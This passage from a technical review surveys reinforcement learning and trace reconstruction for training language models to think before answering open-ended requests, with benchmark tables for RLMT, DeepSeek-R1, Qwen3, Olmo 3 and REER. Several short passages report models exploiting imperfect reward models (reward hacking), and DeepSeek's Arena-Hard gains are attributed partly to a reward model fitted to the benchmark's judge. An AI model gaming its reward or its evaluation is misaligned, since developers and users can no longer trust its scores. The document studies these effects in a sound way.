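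The warm start reduced the MATH-500 score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 45.2 to 40.6 with thinking traces and to 28.8 without them. Reinforcement learning then raised both scores, and the model without traces finished ahead. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never recovered its original score of 74.6, with or without traces. The researchers suggest that the reward model was trained mainly on chat and is a poor guide to mathematics. Scores on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, were also lower than those of the original instruction-tuned models.

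### Prompts, warm-start data and reward models

The researchers varied one part of the training recipe at a time, mostly on the Llama base model. The choice of prompts made a large difference. Thinking models had a chat average of 35.4 after training on real conversations, 32.2 with UltraFeedback and 25.5 with a random sample of Tülu 3. The researchers attribute the lower scores to UltraFeedback's simpler prompts and to Tülu 3's many mathematics problems and prompts meant to bypass safety rules. They tested only thinking models, so it is unclear whether better prompts increase the benefit of thinking or help direct models just as much.

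Increasing the number of prompts from 2,000 to 8,000 also raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 44.1 to 52.3, but raised the WildBench score only from 37.7 to 38.1.

The choice of warm-start teacher mattered less. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a thinking model, so its responses might have unfairly favored the models trained to think. The researchers repeated the experiment with examples from GPT-4.1-mini, and the models trained to think still scored higher after GRPO, 36.7 to 33.2.

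Replacing the reward model had the largest effect:

| Reward model | Direct, chat average | Thinking, chat average | Thinking, MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8.8 | 14.8 | 54.6 |
| Skywork (main runs) | 32.1 | 35.4 | 61.7 |
| Skywork-V2 | 33.1 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

Thinking models score 3 to 6 points higher than non-thinking models with all three reward models, but switching from ArmoRM to Skywork raises the scores of both kinds of model by more than 20 points. A developer with a weak reward model would therefore gain far more from improving it than from adding a reasoning trace.

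Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model can preserve performance outside chat. The PopQA and IFBench results support this, but the MMLU-Redux results in the last column are an exception. Skywork-V2 was the best of the three reward models for chat, but the thinking model trained with it had the lowest MMLU-Redux score, 14 points lower than with the older Skywork model.

Another concern is that, because the reward model is limited, a model that thinks before answering might learn to exploit it faster than one that answers directly. "Training Language Models to Reason Before Answering Open-Ended Requests" tests for this and reports some signs of it, which are relevant to how models exploit imperfect rewards in general.

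### How much the response depends on the trace

The traces average about 260 tokens, which is short by the standards of mathematical reasoning. The researchers varied the length of the trained Llama base model's traces without further training. The chat average, originally 35.4, fell to 27.2 when they cut traces off before 128 tokens and rose to 37.5 when they prompted the model to re-examine any plan of fewer than 513 tokens.

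The drop shows that the model uses its plan when it writes the response. But the drop overstates the plan's value, because the model never learned to work from a plan that stops halfway. With the shortened traces, the model scored below the direct model's 32.1, so an incomplete plan can be worse than no plan. The gain from longer traces is easier to interpret, but it is small and requires doubling the length of a typical trace.

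The algorithm also affects how well the model learns to use its traces. From the same warm-started Llama model, RLMT reached a chat average of 35.4 and TPO reached 27.0. In the zero setting, RLMT scored 15.6 and TPO scored −4.6. TPO depends on a model that can already follow a prompt to think, which may be why it does so badly on a base model.

### From linear to iterative planning

To see what reinforcement learning had changed, the researchers compared the traces of the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after GRPO. GPT-4.1-mini listed the traits of each trace, looked for differences across batches of 20 prompts, and then judged which model showed each trait more strongly on all 1,024 WildBench prompts.

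After the warm start, the model usually planned from the top down, laying out sections and subsections and working through a checklist in order. After GRPO, it tended to list the constraints and subtopics first and group related ideas before settling the details. It also returned to earlier parts of the plan to revise them or connect them with later points. For the library thread, the earlier model might assign a topic to each tweet and proceed from the first to the sixth. The later model might move the address to the fifth tweet because the opening hours need most of the sixth.

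Bhaskar and colleagues see these traits as habits of good writers. The reward model received only the responses, so it could not reward the traits directly. They probably spread because the responses that came after them scored higher. The analysis cannot confirm this, because GRPO also changed how the model writes its responses. A direct test would give the same model linear and iterative plans for the same requests and compare the results. Another limitation is that a language model both proposed and counted the traits, without a human check.

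Traces and responses both grew longer during the zero run of the Llama base model, whereas traces shrank under TPO. TPO's first prompt already elicited long drafts from a chat model, while the zero run started from a base model that had to learn to plan.

### Training on chat and mathematics together

A developer who wants one model for both chat and mathematics can train it with both kinds of reward. An experiment with this approach used the warm-started Llama base model and about 7,100 chat prompts and 8,200 mathematics problems. The problems were limited to those that one of the two models solved in 20% to 80% of 16 attempts, so that most groups would contain both right and wrong answers. Batches alternated between chat, scored by the reward model, and mathematics, scored by checking the answer. Every run lasted 120 steps. Each table cell again gives the direct model's result first, then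 the thinking model's.

| Reinforcement learning on | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (warm start only) | 13.0 / 18.8 | 26.8 / 29.7 | −10.6 / −1.6 |
| Chat | 18.8 / 19.4 | 46.7 / 52.3 | 33.2 / 38.1 |
| Chat and mathematics | 21.4 / 24.0 | 36.6 / 39.0 | 28.8 / 33.2 |
| Mathematics | 21.5 / 24.7 | 25.3 / 28.5 | −7.4 / −1.8 |

Training only on mathematics problems with known answers left the thinking model's chat scores about where they were. The weak chat scores of finished mathematics models also suggest that such training does not improve chat, but this result is stronger evidence because every row uses the same starting model, algorithm and number of steps.

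The mixed run achieved nearly all of the gain on mathematics and most of the gain on WildBench, but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. Part of the shortfall must come from having half as many chat updates. Fewer updates may not explain all of it, since a run on 4,000 chat prompts alone reached 48.5 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 39.0 for the mixed run. The two goals may therefore conflict somewhat. Thinking still scored higher on all three benchmarks, by 2.4 to 4.4 points.

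### DeepSeek-R1

Companies that release reasoning models face the same problem on a larger scale, and most now include a stage of reinforcement learning for general requests. Their technical reports describe what they reward, but usually not how the model would have performed without the reasoning trace, because the companies rarely train a matching model that answers directly.

DeepSeek's approach builds on its earlier direct model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules where an answer can be checked and a reward model elsewhere. For creative writing, the reward model sees only the question and the response. To make the reward model harder to exploit, DeepSeek trained it on preference data that included the reasoning behind each verdict.

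*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds traces to this arrangement. After a small warm start, the model goes through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, then fine-tuning on both reasoning and general examples, and finally a second round of reinforcement learning that includes general requests. The final round combines three rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

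The first reward comes from a rule-based check for mathematics, code and logic. The second comes from one of two reward models, depending on whether the prompt tests helpfulness or safety. The helpfulness model scores only the final response, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scores both the reasoning and the response, because harmful content can appear in either.

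The language reward is also computed from the trace, as the share of its words that are in the target language. A 300-word trace with 30 words in the wrong language scores 0.9. DeepSeek applies this reward to both reasoning and general prompts. It slightly lowered the model's performance, but the company kept it because it made the traces easier to read. DeepSeek-R1's traces therefore receive some supervision, though no reward for helpfulness.

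DeepSeek gathered about 80,000 checkable questions and 66,000 general questions for reinforcement learning. It used the general questions, with preference rewards, only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, because longer training with those rewards encouraged reward hacking.

The scores of successive versions show what each stage did:

| After this stage | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME 2024 |
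|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start and first fine-tuning | 50.1 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 55.8 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| Final mixed reinforcement learning | 87.6 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 79.8 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points but lowered the Arena-Hard score. The final stage added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, but only 1.7 on AIME. These results, from a model with 671 billion parameters, agree with the small mixed experiment above.

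The Arena-Hard result is less impressive because DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had judged using Arena-Hard's own prompt format. The reward model therefore learned to apply much the same instructions as the benchmark's judge. To guard against simpler biases, DeepSeek had each pair judged four times with the responses in random order, kept only clear preferences, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses.

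### Qwen3

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) describes four training stages for the team's largest models. The first two teach reasoning on checkable problems, and the team deliberately removed requests for general text from the warm-start data. The third adds a mode that answers directly, without reasoning first. The examples for this mode include creative writing and role-play, but the thinking examples reuse the checkable problems from the first stage. So the model isn't trained on reasoning traces for emails and stories until the final stage, General RL.

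General RL covers more than 20 kinds of task and uses three types of reward. Rules check formats and explicit instructions, and also check that the model obeys the switch between modes and marks off its trace correctly. For questions with a reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the response against it. For everything else, a reward model trained on human preferences gives a score without a reference. The team describes both model-based rewards as scoring the response, and lists no reward for the content of the trace.

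The team measured the effect of this general RL stage on Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. Arena-Hard rose from 89.4 to 93.8 with thinking and from 88.5 to 92.8 without it, so both modes improved about equally on chat, and thinking ended only one point ahead. IFEval rose from 78.4 in both modes to 85.0 with thinking and 83.2 without it. The thinking mode got slightly worse at reasoning, losing 1.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 0.5 on AIME 2024. The team suspected that training on a wider range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss.

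On a private test of creative writing with a required length, the direct mode still scored far higher, at 87.3 against 73.5. A trace apparently did little to help the model hit a word count, though RLMT's results suggest that it can improve other qualities of a story.

The benefit of thinking varies with model size and task across the family of finished models. The table lists the direct mode first and the thinking mode second.

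| Model | Arena-Hard | Creative Writing v3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 / 76.6 | 53.6 / 61.1 | 6.85 / 7.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6 / 85.8 | 64.5 / 75.0 | 7.15 / 7.59 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 96.1 / 95.6 | 80.4 / 84.6 | 7.70 / 8.03 |

The two small models gain the most, while the largest gains nothing on Arena-Hard, where it has little room to improve. Only the largest model in the table went through General RL. The smaller ones learned by imitating larger Qwen3 models, so their gains reflect what they learned from those models.

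These figures favour thinking more than those from the *R2-Write* pilot. For Qwen3-8B on WritingBench, the pilot found a difference of 0.6 points out of 100, while the Qwen team's difference is equivalent to 4.4 points. The Qwen team used different sampling settings for the two modes, which may explain part of the discrepancy, so the size of the benefit for this model is still uncertain.

### Olmo 3 Think

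Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes its training data as well as its models, so *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually precise account of the mixture. Olmo 3 Think first learns from examples with traces, then from preference pairs with DPO, and finally from reinforcement learning on 104,869 prompts:

| Type of prompt | Number | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 30,186 | 1 if the response meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
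| Mathematics | 30,186 | 1 for a correct answer, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 | Based on tests |
| General chat | 21,387 | Judge's score from 0 to 1 |

Only a fifth of the prompts are general chat, and many of those have a reference answer. A third of the general chat prompts are college-level exam questions, and another third are from Tülu 3, for which Ai2 extracted reference answers. The remaining third, about 7% of the whole mixture, are real conversations from WildChat. The judge, Qwen3-32B with thinking turned off, scores the response against the reference answer if there is one and on general quality otherwise.

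Ai2 leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so rewards that vary more within a group produce larger advantages. Suppose the judge gives four library threads 0.70, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.80. The best thread has an advantage of 0.05. In a mathematics group with one correct answer out of four, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75, fifteen times as large. Unless the judge's scores vary widely, chat prompts will therefore influence the model less than the same number of mathematics prompts.

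The results for the 32-billion-parameter model fit this account:

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | IFBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.1 | 83.9 | 37.0 | 66.2 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 80.6 | 34.4 | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 74.2 | 89.0 | 47.6 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 69.1 | 93.8 | 68.1 | 78.1 |

Longer reinforcement learning kept improving performance on mathematics and precise instruction following, but it erased all of the chat gain from DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 9.5 points, much more than the typical variation between runs of about 1.2 points. The seven-billion-parameter model's score instead rose slightly, from 50.6 to 52.1. The table does not prove that the reward balance caused the loss, since a difference in preferences between the training judge and AlpacaEval's judge may also have contributed.

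IFEval scores rose in Ai2's training but fell in most RLMT runs, probably because Ai2 used a program to check the rules. Reinforcement learning with traces therefore does not have to damage instruction following when a program can check the rules.

This training requires a lot of computation. Olmo's outputs averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, compared with a few hundred tokens of planning in RLMT. The 32-billion-parameter run used about five times as much computing capacity to generate outputs as to update the model. Mathematics and code presumably account for most of the output length. Ai2 removes the traces before scoring its benchmarks and describes the training judge as grading the response.

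### Later reports

More recent systems extend similar designs to images. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) combines rule-based rewards with judge models that compare each response with a reference, including for open-ended tasks. The reference makes judging easier but ties the reward to one example of a good response.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, keeps the sources of reward more separate. For *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), it develops core reasoning with verifiable rewards, trains tool use with a separate kind of reinforcement learning, and uses RLHF for preferences. The RLHF reward model learns from public and in-house ranked responses. As in RLMT, a preference model improves general responses without an answer key, but Naver still uses checkable tasks to teach reasoning.

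## Reconstructing reasoning traces from finished answers

A developer who wants to teach a model to plan essays can find millions of good essays but almost no record of how their writers planned them. RLMT's warm start avoided this problem by having Gemini write both the plan and the response. Another approach is to start with a finished text known to be good and work backwards to a reasoning trace that could have led to it.

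People can reconstruct reasoning traces by hand. For the Chinese dataset *COIG-Writer* (2025), 100 university students took an eight-hour course and then reconstructed the request and the reasoning behind published texts in 51 genres. The final dataset has 1,665 examples. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on these and 20,000 general examples won 62.75% of blind human comparisons in Chinese against a model trained on the general examples alone, but only 46.5% in English. The comparison model had no creative writing in its training data, so the Chinese result may be due as much to the texts as to the traces.

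### How REER searches for a trace

Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, automate the work. Their method, REER, counts a trace as good if it makes the finished answer easy to predict. It measures this by the answer's perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x,z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. REER looks for the trace with the lowest perplexity, $z^*=\arg\min_z \text{PPL}(y\mid x,z)$. There are far too many possible traces to try them all, so it improves one trace a piece at a time:

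1. Give a generator model the request and the finished answer, and ask for the thinking behind the answer. Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.
2. Pick one segment of this trace and ask the generator for more detailed versions of it, with the answer and the rest of the trace in view.
3. Put each version into the trace and compute the perplexity of the answer.
4. Keep the version with the lowest perplexity, or the original segment if none beats it.
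5. Repeat with other segments until the perplexity reaches a target or the search reaches its limit.

Suppose the known answer is a 200-token library thread, with a perplexity of 8.0 given the first trace. One segment of the trace notes only that the thread should include practical details. A candidate edit adds that the opening hours belong at the end, once readers have decided to come. The thread ends with the hours, so its perplexity falls to 7.4 and REER accepts the edit. For the next segment, the candidate edit is a plan to open with a joke about overdue books. The thread opens with a child getting her first library card, so the perplexity rises to 7.7 and REER rejects the edit.

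The accepted edit makes this exact thread about six million times more probable, because the small gain at each token multiplies over 200 tokens: $(8.0/7.4)^{200}\approx 5.9\times 10^6$. The rejected joke might have led to an equally good thread, but perplexity measures only how well a trace fits this particular thread.

An edit that copied the first tweet word for word would probably have scored best. The objective doesn't prevent such copying, so REER relies on its prompts, which include a promise not to copy the solution. The prompts also ask for phrases such as "hmm" and "wait" to encourage second thoughts. Wang and colleagues found that student models could fall into repetitive thinking, so they discarded traces that contained repetition or still showed hesitation in the last tenth.

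### DeepWriting-20K and the model trained on it

The resulting dataset, DeepWriting-20K, has 20,000 traces for about 16,000 requests in 25 categories. Some answers are stories from a Reddit writing forum, with upvotes as a rough guide to quality. Others are classics from Project Gutenberg, and GPT-4o invented requests to fit them. The rest come from collections such as WildChat, where ChatGPT wrote the answers.

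The training that Wang and colleagues describe partly copies stronger models, although they present REER as a way to teach reasoning without doing so. Besides the ChatGPT answers, they used about 17,000 traces on mathematics, code and science that other developers had distilled from reasoning models.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on the mixture produced DeepWriter-8B. Its average over the six WritingBench domains is 71.8, compared with 75.7 for GPT-4o, 60.4 for Claude 3.5 and 53.0 for LongWriter-8B, an open model built for long texts. LongWriter-8B started from a Llama model, so its large gap to DeepWriter-8B partly reflects the different base model. On LongBench-Write, a test of very long texts, DeepWriter-8B scored 91.3, ahead of GPT-4o at 83.1 but behind Claude 3.7 at 97.8.

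Ablations, in which the researchers removed one ingredient at a time, are more informative:

| Training data | WritingBench average | HelloBench, creative continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 71.8 | 87.5 |
| First-draft traces, without the edit search | 68.0 | 84.5 |
| No "hmm" or "wait" in the prompts | 69.3 | 82.8 |
| Fewer long traces | 69.5 | 84.1 |
| No DeepWriting data | 62.7 | 73.7 |

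The edit search raises the WritingBench score by about four points. The hesitation phrases matter mostly for literature and the arts, where the score fell from 70.6 to 62.0 without them.

The last row removes the essays and stories along with their traces, so the nine-point drop could come from losing either. Separating the two effects would require a model trained on the same answers without traces, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

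Later comparisons are less favorable to REER. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a model trained on REER's traces scored 73.1 on WritingBench, only 1.3 points above the ordinary Qwen3-8B. On research reports it did worse than Qwen3-8B, covering 60.0% of the key points compared with 63.8%, and contradicting 4.9% of them compared with 2.6%.

In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that their model beats DeepWriter-8B by more than ten points on Creative Writing v3. They generate traces forwards, with a model that reasons from the request alone, samples several continuations whenever it writes a word like "wait", and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. But they also applied reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the likelihood of a reference answer, so the comparison doesn't show that the traces caused the lead.

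### Reasoning or rationalisation

The main objection to REER is that its generator samples traces from $P(z\mid x,y)$, with the answer given, while the student must learn to produce them from $P(z\mid x)$, without it. In the library example, a reconstructed trace might compare three openings and settle on the child with the library card, but the generator was given an answer that already contained that opening. A student that imitates the trace may learn to sound decisive without learning how to choose an opening.

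*Recon* (2026), which is about predicting what users will do, gives an example. If someone orders orange juice, "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both explain the order. Perplexity would favour the second explanation because it makes orange juice more likely than water. REER's objective has the strength of penalising vague traces, but it cannot establish whether the person was thinking either of these things. STaR's filter, which keeps only traces that reach the known answer, is not an alternative for free text.

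Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much such traces depend on the answer. They took 10,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, paired them with strong responses, and had Qwen3-4B-Thinking reconstruct the traces. They used three measures:

- Word overlap is the share of the answer's content words, leaving out those already in the request and giving rare words more weight, that turn up in the trace.
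- Generation dynamics are about how far the answer steers each step of the trace. The measure is the average drop in entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, when the model can see the answer:

$$\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_t\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,z_{<t})\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y,z_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

- Recoverability is the fraction of the answer's surprise that the trace removes. With $\ell$ as the average log-probability per token, it is

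$$\frac{\ell(y\mid x,z)-\ell(y\mid x)}{-\ell(y\mid x)},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1.

For a given answer, recoverability rises exactly when perplexity falls. If the library thread had a perplexity of 9.0 with no trace, the accepted edit would raise recoverability from 5.4% to 8.9%. REER treats that increase as an improvement, while Peng and colleagues treat it as a possible sign of leakage, though they concede that any useful trace should help predict the answer to some extent. Neither measure can distinguish a trace that contains a good plan from one that copies the answer in disguise, so low perplexity is weak evidence that a trace is worth imitating.

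### Telling the writer not to look

The obvious remedy is to tell the generator not to reveal the answer, as REER does in its prompts. Peng and colleagues tested a plain version of this instruction and one with threats. The table scales each measure from 0 to 100, where 0 is the level of a trace written without seeing the answer.

| How the trace was written | Word overlap | Generation dynamics | Recoverability |
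|---|---|---|---|
| Answer visible, no special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told not to, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Abstract skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction slightly reduced word overlap but made each step depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. On their account, a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. This is plausible, but the experiment measures the dependence, not its cause.

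The effect is also fragile. With Qwen3-8B, the score for generation dynamics rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 under the plain instruction. An earlier version of the study used a different measure, based on how uncertainty varies over the trace. The researchers dropped that measure partly because the instruction's effect almost disappeared in a cleaner rerun. The evidence against suppression is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the skeleton, which reduced all three measures on both models.

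### Writing an abstract skeleton first

The skeleton method has two stages. The generator first writes a list of steps, each with one of eight labels (such as plan, infer, evaluate or backtrack) and a short description that leaves out the answer's content. For the library thread, a step might read "plan: decide where practical details belong", without mentioning the hours or the last tweet. The generator then writes the full trace from this list. It can see the answer in both stages, so the skeleton makes copying less likely but does not rule it out.

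Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a large model to write traces in this format more reliably, because a prompted model sometimes skipped labels or leaked details. They trained students on traces for 100,000 Arena requests. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Traces used in training | Arena-Hard v2 | IFEval | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer visible, no special instruction | 50.8 | 80.0 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
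| Told not to reveal the answer | 51.5 | 81.2 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| Skeleton, by prompt | 56.3 | 82.9 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, from the fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 83.7 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

The skeleton helped on every benchmark. Suppression hurt on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, but helped a little on the other three. So for single requests, greater dependence on the answer did not make the student worse.

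Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on AIME, so even the best trained version lost more than 25 points. Peng and colleagues attribute much of the damage to answer-visible traces, but they note that the training data contained no comparable mathematics. Without a student trained on answer-blind traces for the same requests, we can't tell from the AIME scores how much each factor contributed.

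### Evidence from mathematics

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how seeing the answer affects the value of reasoning traces as training data. Qwen3-8B generated traces for the same 935 mathematics problems with and without the answer. The researchers kept only the correct traces and trained one copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on traces generated with the answer scored 78.9 on MATH-500, while the other scored 95.1. On AIME, the gap was 27.2 points.

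Most of the harm came from the instruction to reason towards the answer. When the answer was visible but the instruction was neutral, the drop on MATH-500 shrank from 16.2 points to about one. Telling the model to derive the answer before stating it reduced the drop to 4.3 points, so an instruction that resembles suppression worked fairly well. REER's opening prompt is closer to the harmful instruction, since it asks for thinking that makes the finished text feel inevitable.

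It is unclear how much of this applies to essays. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice exams, where students need little derivation, and an essay has no single result to derive. In mathematics, cutting only the line where the answer first leaked into a trace recovered 83% of the loss among the worst traces. An essay's answer is spread over the whole text, so leakage would be harder to find and remove.

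The skeleton does not carry over to mathematics either. In Tang, Pan and colleagues' *CoTranslator* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 7.7 on six mathematics benchmarks after training on skeleton traces, 21.7 with suppression and 27.2 with answer-blind traces that had reached the right answer. Skeletons leave out specific values, which may matter much more in a calculation than in an essay plan. *CoTranslator* instead trains a model to rewrite answer-visible traces in the manner of answer-blind ones. This method averaged 27.5, but it needs examples of answer-blind traces that reached the known answer, which are not available for essays.

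### Reconstruction compared with copying a stronger model

Wang and colleagues object to distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, because it is expensive and because the student cannot surpass its teacher. Distillation needs one call to the teacher per example, while REER with ten segments and three candidates for each would need about thirty short generations and thirty scorings of the answer. REER therefore saves money only if its generator is much cheaper than the teacher. Reconstruction has a clearer advantage when the teacher's traces are hidden or when the best answers come from people.

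In mathematics, reconstructing traces from known answers can take less computation than generating them without seeing the answer and then checking the results, which can take many attempts. Tang and colleagues trained two four-billion-parameter student models on reconstructed traces and kept 95% of the accuracy that the checked traces gave, for an estimated 36% of the computation.

In at least one case, distillation does run into the ceiling set by its teacher. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the outputs of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, and the student scored 78.8 on WritingBench. The teacher scores 79.1, so by this measure the student had almost nothing left to learn from it. But the model trained on REER's traces scored nearly six points below the distilled student, so REER's higher ceiling was of little use here.

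Reconstructed traces can outperform ordinary ones when the reconstruction method is better. Peng and colleagues compared reconstructed traces with ordinary ones from Qwen3-Max-Preview on 16,000 requests. The ordinary traces gave an Arena-Hard score of 45.2, or 46.7 when the teacher picked the best of three. Plain reconstruction gave 44.0, the prompted skeleton 48.2 and the fine-tuned skeleton writer 55.1. This is the best evidence for reconstruction on open-ended requests, but the ordinary traces came with their own responses, so response quality may explain part of the difference.

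It is harder to establish whether the student learns more than a format. The model in REER's ablation without DeepWriting data had already trained on mathematics and code traces, so the format alone cannot explain its lower score. REER lacks a control trained on the same responses without traces. Liu and colleagues ran one on their own synthetic data, in which a writer model revises drafts after criticism. Training on the final responses alone raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.8 to 76.7, and adding the traces raised it to 80.7, so a little over half of the gain in that experiment came from better responses.

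The content of a trace can also help without any training. When Jiang and colleagues put a stronger model's trace into Qwen3-8B's prompt, Qwen3-8B's score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard rose from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8, depending on which model wrote the trace. A stronger model's trace is therefore not always much more useful than the weaker model's own.

The teacher's real trace is also not necessarily the best one to learn from. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that students trained on reconstructed traces for mathematics, science and code sometimes did better than students trained on the originals. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, kept a teacher's answers fixed and rewrote its traces in the style of the student's model family, which raised two coding scores by 3.7 and 7.1 points. These gains could be noise,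 because they come from single training runs, and in one run a score fell from 66 to 34 and then recovered to 65.

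## Rewarding a trace for making a reference answer more likely

REER uses perplexity to choose traces for a training set, and its generator sees the finished answer when writing them. Perplexity and related measures can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes a trace from the request alone, so it cannot simply work backwards from the reference answer. The trainer then appends that answer, and the reward increases with the probability the model assigns to it.

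This reward needs no judge or reward model, only requests paired with good answers. It also takes little compute, because the model scores an existing answer in a single pass and doesn't have to write one. *NOVER* (2025), one of the methods below, reports that scoring takes about 5% of training time.

### One correct answer

The reward follows from the RLVR objective. If exactly one string $y^*$ counts as correct, then for any trace $z$

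$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\,\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z).$$

RLVR samples an answer and checks it. VeriFree, introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), instead uses the probability that the model would answer correctly as the reward. The two objectives are equal in expectation, but only when exactly one string is correct. If 8/5 and 1.6 are both right, VeriFree rewards only the form in the dataset.

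VeriFree also removes some noise. Suppose that after a certain trace the model answers correctly 30% of the time. RLVR's reward is then 1 or 0 depending on luck, with a variance of 0.21, while VeriFree's is always 0.3. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of VeriFree's gradient estimate is never greater than RLVR's. The gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

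The first part makes useful traces more likely, and the second trains the model to write the reference answer after them. The probability in front weights both parts. If the model counts seven apples in a trace and the reference answer is 6, the weight is close to zero, so the model hardly learns to write 6 after reasoning its way to 7.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers of fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the 8B model rose from 59.8 to 67.2 with the likelihood reward, and reached 65.9 when a separate trained verifier checked its answers instead. At 1.7B the two methods scored about the same, at 46.9 and 47.0. For short factual answers, the likelihood reward works about as well as a verifier and is simpler to run.

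### Why long answers break the reward

A 200-token library thread has a joint probability of only $0.9^{200}\approx 7\times10^{-10}$, even if the model gives every token a probability of 0.9. A better plan that raised each token's probability to 0.91 would make the thread about nine times more probable, but the reward and the update would still be practically zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would restore the scale, but it would also give nearly all the credit to the trace that made the thread most probable, even if that trace raised each token's probability only slightly more than the others did.

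Taking the logarithm solves the scaling problem, since the two threads then score −21.1 and −18.9. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses this log-probability as its reward for questions with a marked final answer. But the logarithm causes another problem on long answers. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained two 3B models on mathematical proofs and on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. They compared both rewards with ordinary SFT on the same answers without a trace. The table gives the perplexity of held-out reference answers (lower is better) and the trace length in tokens, including a few formatting tokens.

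| Model and data | Perplexity before training | Probability reward | Log-probability reward | SFT, no trace | Trace length before → after log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 → 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 → 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 → 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 → 17 |

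The models learned little or nothing from the probability reward. The log-probability reward gave almost exactly the same results as SFT, because the traces had nearly disappeared and the models had learned to answer directly. When the answers were short and mathematical, the models kept writing traces, and these were clearly useful. Llama solved 43.3% of the MATH test problems with the log-probability reward, compared with 14.4% after SFT without a trace.

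Kwiatkowski and colleagues have only a partial explanation. Before training, longer traces tended to go with lower probabilities for the reference answer, so the reward at first favoured shorter traces. A long answer may also give the model room to work things out internally as it writes. Penalising short traces kept the traces long but made the results worse, and a warm start kept their length stable but only matched SFT. More training might change this, since JEPO, a related method, eventually beat SFT on long answers in runs about ten times as long. The experiment measured only how well the models predicted the reference answers, not whether readers or judges preferred the responses.

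### Averages and ranks

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. They then subtract $r'$, the average that the same answer gets with no trace:

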